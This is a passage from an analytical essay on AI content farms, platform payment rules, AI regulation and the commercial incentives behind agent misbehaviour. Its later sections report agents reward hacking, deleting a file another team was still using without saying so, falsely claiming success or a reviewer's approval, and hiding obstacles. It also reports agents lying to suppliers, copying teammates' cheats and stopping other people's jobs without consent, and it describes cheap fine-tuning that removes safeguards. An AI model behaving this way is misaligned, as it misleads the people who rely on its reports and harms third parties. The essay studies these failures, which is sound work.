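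The file costs a small publisher almost nothing, though a wrong account number can stop the publisher's income until somebody notices. The file only confirms who may sell the ad space, so an MFA site or AI content farm can list its sellers truthfully and pass the check every time.

### New limits on paying for AI content

YouTube, Meta and X have all tightened their payment rules since 2025, and they have published very little about the results.

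| Platform and date | Change | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, July 2025 | Clarified that mass-produced and repetitive videos cannot earn money | None on earnings or uploads |
| Meta, July 2025 | Began to withhold pay and reach from Facebook accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's work | Action against about 500,000 spam accounts in the preceding half-year |
| X, January 2026 | Stopped paying for engagement with replies | None on the amount of reply spam afterwards |
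| X, March 2026 | Began to suspend pay for 90 days for unlabelled AI videos of armed conflict | None |

YouTube described its change as a minor update to an existing rule. McClure (2026) reports in *YouTube Explains Its AI Slop Policy* that YouTube still allows AI-generated videos, but some of their creators don't qualify for payment. In January 2026 Kapwing checked the 100 AI slop channels with the most subscribers in its earlier count and found that 16, with 4.7 billion views between them, had disappeared or lost their videos. This suggests that YouTube had begun to act against large channels, but the payment rule may not have been the reason, and 84 of the channels remained.

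Meta's figure of 500,000 accounts measures how much enforcement it carried out. If the owners opened as many new accounts, the number of actions would rise while the amount of spam stayed the same. The rules on AI videos give operators a reason to hide their use of AI when a label would reduce their audience, unless the platform can detect it without their help.

The platforms could measure the effects themselves. If YouTube applied a new rule to a random half of eligible channels three months before the others, it could compare uploads, views and earnings in the two groups. It could also count how many owners of demonetised channels returned under another name. Outside researchers can make a similar comparison between channels only when a rule has a sharp cut-off, such as YouTube's 2018 requirement of 1,000 subscribers.

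### What each remedy costs honest operators

When bad operators are rare, even a low error rate can affect many honest ones. Suppose 200 of 10,000 websites are slop, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 180 slop sites and 98 honest ones, so about 35% of the flagged sites are honest. Platforms seldom publish such figures. In January 2025, Meta said that one or two of every ten of its content removals may have been mistakes.

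Wrongful demotion is less drastic than removal but harder to notice, because the publisher sees only a drop in visitors. Demonetisation protects speech better because it leaves the audience in place, but it has little effect on an operator who earns from links, products or an outside website, as many of the Facebook spam pages did.

Delayed payment gives a platform time to investigate, and it slows reinvestment. In the earlier hypothetical example, careful work returned 1.5 times its cost and mass production returned 4 times. If each round takes a month and operators reinvest all their revenue, their money grows 3.4 times in three months with careful work and 64 times with mass production. If operators aren't paid until the end of the third month, it grows only 1.5 times and 4 times. The careful publisher then needs three times as much cash to keep publishing every month, which is hardest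 for someone without savings or credit.

Deposits are a greater burden for people who run many accounts. At $500 an account, a hundred accounts tie up $50,000. Honest beginners still have to come up with $500 and trust the platform not to confiscate it unfairly.

Identity checks strengthen most other penalties, because a banned operator cannot return as easily. Some evidence comes from Taiwan, where scam ads fell by about 90% after the government required platforms to verify advertisers, according to internal Meta documents that Reuters described in December 2025. The documents reportedly also showed that people in other countries saw some of the blocked ads instead, so the worldwide fall was smaller. Identity checks reduce honest operators' privacy, and people without the right documents may be unable to join.

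Agent identification applies a similar idea to software. In one scheme, an operator publishes a cryptographic key, its agent signs each request to a website with the matching secret key, and the website checks the signature. The website can then limit, charge or block that operator's agents. A signature proves who sent the request but not that the sender is honest. A site that blocks every unsigned agent will also exclude hobbyists who have not set up signing.

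| Remedy | Effect on a bad operator | Cost to an honest small operator | Evidence on errors or effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Ends revenue from the account | Loss of audience and income | 10% to 20% of Meta's removals may have been mistakes |
| Demotion | Brings fewer visitors | Losses that are hard to detect or appeal against | Panda reached 84% of the most-blocked sites; wrongful demotions unknown |
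| Demonetisation | Ends payouts but leaves other income | Lost pay | Error rate unknown |
| Delayed payment | Slows reinvestment | More cash needed to keep working | Error rate unknown |
| Deposit | Makes proven deception expensive | Money tied up | Fewer false sales in a simulated market, except in a price war |
| Identity check | Makes a return after a ban harder | Paperwork, less privacy, some exclusion | Large fall in scam ads in Taiwan, some displacement abroad |
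| Agent identification | Lets sites block or charge a known operator | Setup, and blocks on unsigned agents | Too new to judge |
| Liability | Adds fines or compensation | Legal advice and insurance | Depends on finding the operator and collecting the money |

Identity checks and deposits look most useful against operators who treat accounts as disposable. Panda-style demotion suits cases where no single page breaks a rule. Platforms still have to detect bad conduct under all of these measures, and they must catch a larger share of it as production gets cheaper.

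### When the platform earns from the bad operator

A platform that takes a share of revenue loses money when it enforces its rules. Reuters reported in November 2025 that, according to internal documents, Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. According to the same documents, Meta earned about $7 billion a year from the most obviously suspicious scam ads.

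Reuters reported that Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Meta charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices for their ads. If the estimates were accurate, Meta was willing to keep up to 19 fraudulent advertisers to avoid banning one honest one. The higher price should drive some scammers away, but Meta also collects it from those who stay.

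According to the documents, in early 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million over six months. That limit was about 4% of the $3.5 billion that scam ads with a higher legal risk brought in over a similar period. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, which is less than two months of revenue from those ads.

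Meta replied that the documents gave a selective and distorted view. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate rough and too broad because it included many legitimate ads, but he did not provide a corrected one. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta also said that users' reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half in 18 months and that it had removed over 134 million scam ads in 2025. Reports may have fallen because there were fewer scams or because people stopped reporting them.

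Google faced a similar conflict over content farms, but it still reduced the number of visitors it sent to eHow, Demand Media's site. Google kept part of what advertisers paid through its arrangements with Demand Media, which still provided 56% of Demand Media's revenue in 2013, so sending fewer visitors meant giving up some income. But poor search results could have driven people to another search engine, and Google earns far more from ads beside its own results. By contrast, a person who loses money to a scam ad on Facebook may keep using the site because their friends and groups are there. Platforms are therefore most likely to act when bad operators threaten a larger source of income, or when fines exceed what the operators bring in.

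### Whom the law reaches

The new American laws on frontier AI apply to the companies that train the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents and the larger ones to publish safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

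These laws would not stop a network of AI-made health sites, because the operator did not train the model and the harm falls well below the level the laws address. California's definition of a catastrophic risk, for example, requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Consumer-protection law applies to operators of any size. In the United States, the FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and since October 2024 a rule has specifically banned fake reviews and testimonials, including those made with AI. Each violation can carry a penalty of more than $50,000. The rule could cover a testimonial in which an invented customer praises a liver supplement, but regulators would still have to find the seller and collect the fine.

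American platforms have more money but also more legal protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields them from liability for what their users post. Courts have not settled how far it covers text that a company's own chatbot writes, so a companion app may be more exposed to liability than a video platform.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain any decision to remove, demote or demonetise someone's content. All but the smallest must also offer an appeal, which helps honest operators penalised by mistake. Online marketplaces must collect their traders' identity details, and the largest platforms must assess the risks their services create. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy its blue "verified" mark without a meaningful identity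 check.

New York and California have laws specifically for companion apps. New York's took effect in November 2025 and requires operators to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person, and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It imposes similar duties, adds protection for minors and gives injured users a right to sue. An early draft of SB 243 would also have banned unpredictable rewards that keep people engaged, but legislators removed the ban.

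Neither law forbids an app from making an adult feel guilty for saying goodbye. A Washington State law that takes effect in January 2027 bans manipulative ways of keeping users engaged, but that ban protects only minors. An adult would have to rely on general consumer law and show that the pressure was unfair or deceptive.

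## What the evidence implies for aligning deployed agents

A platform's payment rules affect only the operators on that platform, whereas a developer can change every agent that runs on its model. But how often agents cheat also depends on which models operators choose. Suppose half of all agents run on a model that cheats on 1% of tasks and half on one that cheats on 60%. Agents then cheat on 30.5% of tasks overall. If the second developer halves its model's rate, the overall rate falls to 15.5%. If neither model changes but operators move to the second until 80% of agents use it, perhaps because it is cheaper, the overall rate rises to 48.2%.

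### Harmful businesses made of harmless requests

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. A model can judge a request only by its text and whatever comes with it. It has no information about the operator's other requests, where the output will appear or who will pay for it.

A supplement seller might ask for a script about liver health, a picture of a friendly older woman in a white coat, and twenty versions of a headline. A health charity could send the same three requests. The harm comes when the seller combines the results into an invented doctor who promotes a useless capsule. AutoBait's operator likewise asked for little more than dramatic slides and natural-looking photographs.

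A stricter model could refuse such requests, but it would mostly turn away honest people. If one request in 200 for a dramatic health article came from a content farm, refusing them all would block 199 legitimate requests for each harmful one.

Refusal training works better when the instruction itself is harmful, such as an order to tell customers that the agent has sent refunds when it hasn't. But operators often don't need to give such an order. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, agents gave wrong answers because the surviving prompts told them to be brief.

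### How widely models differ

In December 2026, the AI security firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating, or reward hacking, means passing a task's check while defeating its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

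| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These averages over 25 scenarios are imprecise. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank means little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and also sells private evaluations to developers.

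Rates in everyday work may be different. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. Some agents claimed a reviewing agent's approval that they had never received.

A model can also do well on one kind of honesty and worse on another. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra reported that in two tests the model failed to mention obstacles to its work, such as a missing file, more often than its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception". An operator who chose the model for its 0.8% could still receive a report that doesn't explain why part of the job is missing.

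### When the honest model earns more

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a client pays $10 for each task it accepts, and that two models can each do 90% of the tasks. On the other 10%, the honest model reports that it failed and earns nothing, while the dishonest one submits fake work. If the client catches half the fakes, the honest model is more profitable when each discovered fake costs the operator more than $10 in penalties and lost business. If the client catches 2%, that cost has to exceed $490.

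A software contractor could easily lose more than $490 if a regular client discovered a fake, but an anonymous freelancer might lose only a rating and could open a new account.

Accuracy often doesn't affect how much an ad-funded page earns, so the operator has no financial reason to pay extra for a more honest model.

### What happens when one developer refuses

An operator whose developer refuses the work can look for another. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 operators use AI for the same harmful business and that 40 of them rely on one developer. When it refuses to serve them, three quarters switch to another model and the other ten give up. The total falls from 100 operators to 90, or by 10%:

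fall in harmful use = developer's share × fraction of its operators who give up

Someone else would have supplied 30 of these operators anyway, but not the ten who gave up, so the developer could make that argument only about the 30.

How many give up depends on what switching costs. Suppose the operators' monthly profits range evenly from zero to $400, and that using the next-best model costs an extra $100 a month. The quarter of operators who earn less than $100 will stop. Other conditions give very different results:

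| Situation | Operators who lose their supplier | Extra monthly cost of switching | Fraction who give up | Fall in harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer refuses | 40% | $100 | 25% | 10% |
| Switching is harder | 40% | $200 | 50% | 20% |
| A good open-weight model exists | 40% | $20 | 5% | 2% |
| Developers refuse jointly | 90% | $100 | 25% | 22.5% |
| Developers refuse jointly, and only a poor model is left | 90% | $300 | 75% | 67.5% |

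A joint standard affects more operators and can remove their best alternatives. But a good open-weight model would undo most of this effect. If operators in the last row could switch for only $20, harmful use would fall by 4.5%.

The harm may fall by less than the number of operators does, because those who remain can take over the audience of those who left. Operators who switch to open-weight models may also get a less reliable model. Each of the four open-weight models that Gray Swan tested cheated at least four times as often as Claude Opus 5.5.

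Developers that agree on whom to refuse might break competition law, but a legislature could impose the same duty on all of them. One proposal is strict liability, which would make a company pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) warns that this might not work, could restrict open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. The developer of an open-weight model may earn nothing from a stranger's copy and cannot switch it off, so strict liability would give it a strong reason not to release the weights. A developer that took over its customers' business would see more of what its agents do, but would also profit when they mislead people.

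### Rules that operators cannot override

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish limits on what operators can make their models do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates root-level rules from defaults that users and operators ("developers" in OpenAI's terms) can change. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that when instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority.

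OpenAI revised these rules in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it describes five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists user protections that operators cannot override. Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, manipulate users against their own interests, or help with clearly illegal actions against them. It must also refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. If Claude follows these rules, the operator of a companion app cannot use it to play a character that insists it is human or makes lonely people feel guilty for leaving.

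Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises that its models always follow its published guidelines. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude. In its constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to be honest with everyone it deals with, but a month after Anthropic published it, Claude Opus 4.6 lied to simulated suppliers and to a customer who wanted a refund.

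These rules also mainly protect the people who talk to the model. In a content pipeline, the only "user" may be the operator's own script. A rule against manipulating users therefore does little to protect the readers, the advertisers or the newspaper whose story the pipeline copies, because none of them take part in the conversation.

### Closing accounts and limiting fine-tuning

A developer that serves its own model can look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that groups conversations by topic while keeping their details private. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. The conversations broke the company's rules only when taken together, and Anthropic removed the accounts. A developer can therefore recognise a content farm's requests in bulk even when the model has no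 reason to refuse any one of them.

Such searches also have drawbacks. They require developers to analyse what customers write, and a marketing agency with fifty honest clients might send prompts as repetitive as a spammer's. They also miss anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

Developers publish threat reports on some of the misuse they find. Anthropic's August 2025 report described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered Claude to romance scammers for writing emotionally intelligent messages. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. These reports show that developers can find commercial misuse, but, like fraud investigations, they cover only the operators who were caught. They rarely establish whether those operators came back.

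An operator that loses an account can easily come back if it is able to get thousands more. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities.

Fine-tuning needs separate limits because it can remove the refusals that a developer trained into the model. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, broke its safeguards. Harmless training data also weakened them, though less, so a developer has to test the fine-tuned model as well as screen the data. Testing can still miss problems, as standard safety tests did when Williams and colleagues' therapy model gave harmful advice.

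### Testing agents under orders to make money

Vending-Bench compares different models, so it cannot isolate the effect of an instruction to maximise profit. Developers could isolate it by running the same model on the same task with three prompts. The first would describe only the task, the second would also ask for as much revenue as possible, and the third would ask for revenue but forbid deceiving anyone. Comparing the first two would measure the effect of the commercial instruction. Comparing the last two would show how much money honesty costs the operator and whether a one-line rule is enough to prevent deception.

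Researchers also need a reliable way to count the deception. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in coding tasks, so software can recognise cheating without a human or AI judge. A commercial version could give a sales agent a customer who will buy only if the product has a feature it lacks, then check the agent's claims against the product's specification. The benchmark also varies how much the prompt tells the agent about the shortcut, to test whether a warning prevents cheating its writer did not anticipate. Operators' warnings would also be incomplete, because nobody can list every way to mislead a customer.

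Gray Swan already tests for dark patterns, which are manipulative design tactics. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 30.7% on that test, where lower is better, compared with 18.6% for cheating. A buyer who looked only at the cheating score would miss the model's tendency to use dark patterns, which matters more to a companion app's users.

### Misconduct that appears only in groups

Tests of single agents can miss behaviour that spreads between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six models. The agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too.

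Rejecting a cheat did little to prevent more cheating. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat. Seeing an accepted cheat also affected later work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen one cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. An operator who catches a cheat should therefore probably delete it from the shared record, not just mark it as wrong.

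Nobody paid these agents or removed the unsuccessful ones, so bad behaviour can spread without market selection. In a commercial team, copying between agents and market selection could combine. For example, one agent could find a trick that passes the client's check, its teammates could copy it, and the operator could then expand the team because it brings in more money.

Agents that serve different people can also interfere with one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving a whole group with separate agents for each person. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not.

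Part of the trouble was that no agent took charge. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so an operator who selected agents by total output would tend to keep the ones that interfere.

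In another setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the single agent honoured a particular person's request about twice as often as the teams did. According to an AI judge, Opus 5 agents made unsupported claims about people in 58% of team runs. Paliskara and colleagues had not checked the AI judge against human judgement.

Some remedies did not require a new model. When software stopped the assistants from placing an order until they had read their messages, they honoured the request in 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed, compared with 46% when those runs were repeated without that check. In a medical clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

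Paliskara and colleagues studied agents serving people who could all gain from a compromise. Competing operators have less reason to accept a shared coordinator, and a coordinator that set prices for rival sellers would be running a cartel. The more useful lesson for such markets is that a platform can require agents to read, wait or ask before they act, whichever model they run on.

### Do paying customers already select for good behaviour?

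An optimist can reply that most businesses want agents that do the job, and that developers lose customers when their agents cheat. Faisal reports that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter told TechCrunch, "You want to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default." TechCrunch's article, which InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reproduces in Ukrainian, says the tracker should help companies judge the risks of deploying a model.

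Users do notice misbehaviour. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, roughly a fifth of which describe significant or severe damage. Nobody has verified these reports, and an AI model classified them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a smaller list by the evaluation group METR, contains 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

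Gray Swan's results are also consistent with developers responding to such complaints. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But developers have other reasons to reduce cheating, including safety and the accuracy of their own research. Customer pressure has not eliminated cheating, either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

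How far the optimist is right depends on how the operator earns money:

| Source of revenue | When misbehaviour costs the operator money |
|---|---|
| Fees per task | When the client can find the fault and might otherwise have returned |
| Subscriptions | When users can judge the service and leave easily, as with many work tools |
| Trading profit | When the agent's errors lose the operator's own money, but not when it harms other traders |
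| Commissions | When buyers return the product or the seller withholds the commission |
| Platform payouts | When viewers leave or the platform stops paying |
| Ad impressions | When visitors or advertisers leave, which inaccuracy alone seldom causes |

The argument is strongest for fees and for subscriptions to work tools, where the person who pays also uses the result. It is weak for ad-funded pages and for companion apps whose users stay because they have become dependent.

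Even a careful client mainly selects for agents that are honest with that client. A company might want an agent that never fakes a test result, yet still profit when the same agent invents a rival offer to get a discount from a supplier. Developers sell to the company, not to its supplier, so they have less commercial reason to train agents not to lie to suppliers. Boudry's comparison with domestication has a similar limit, since breeders select for traits that suit their own purposes.
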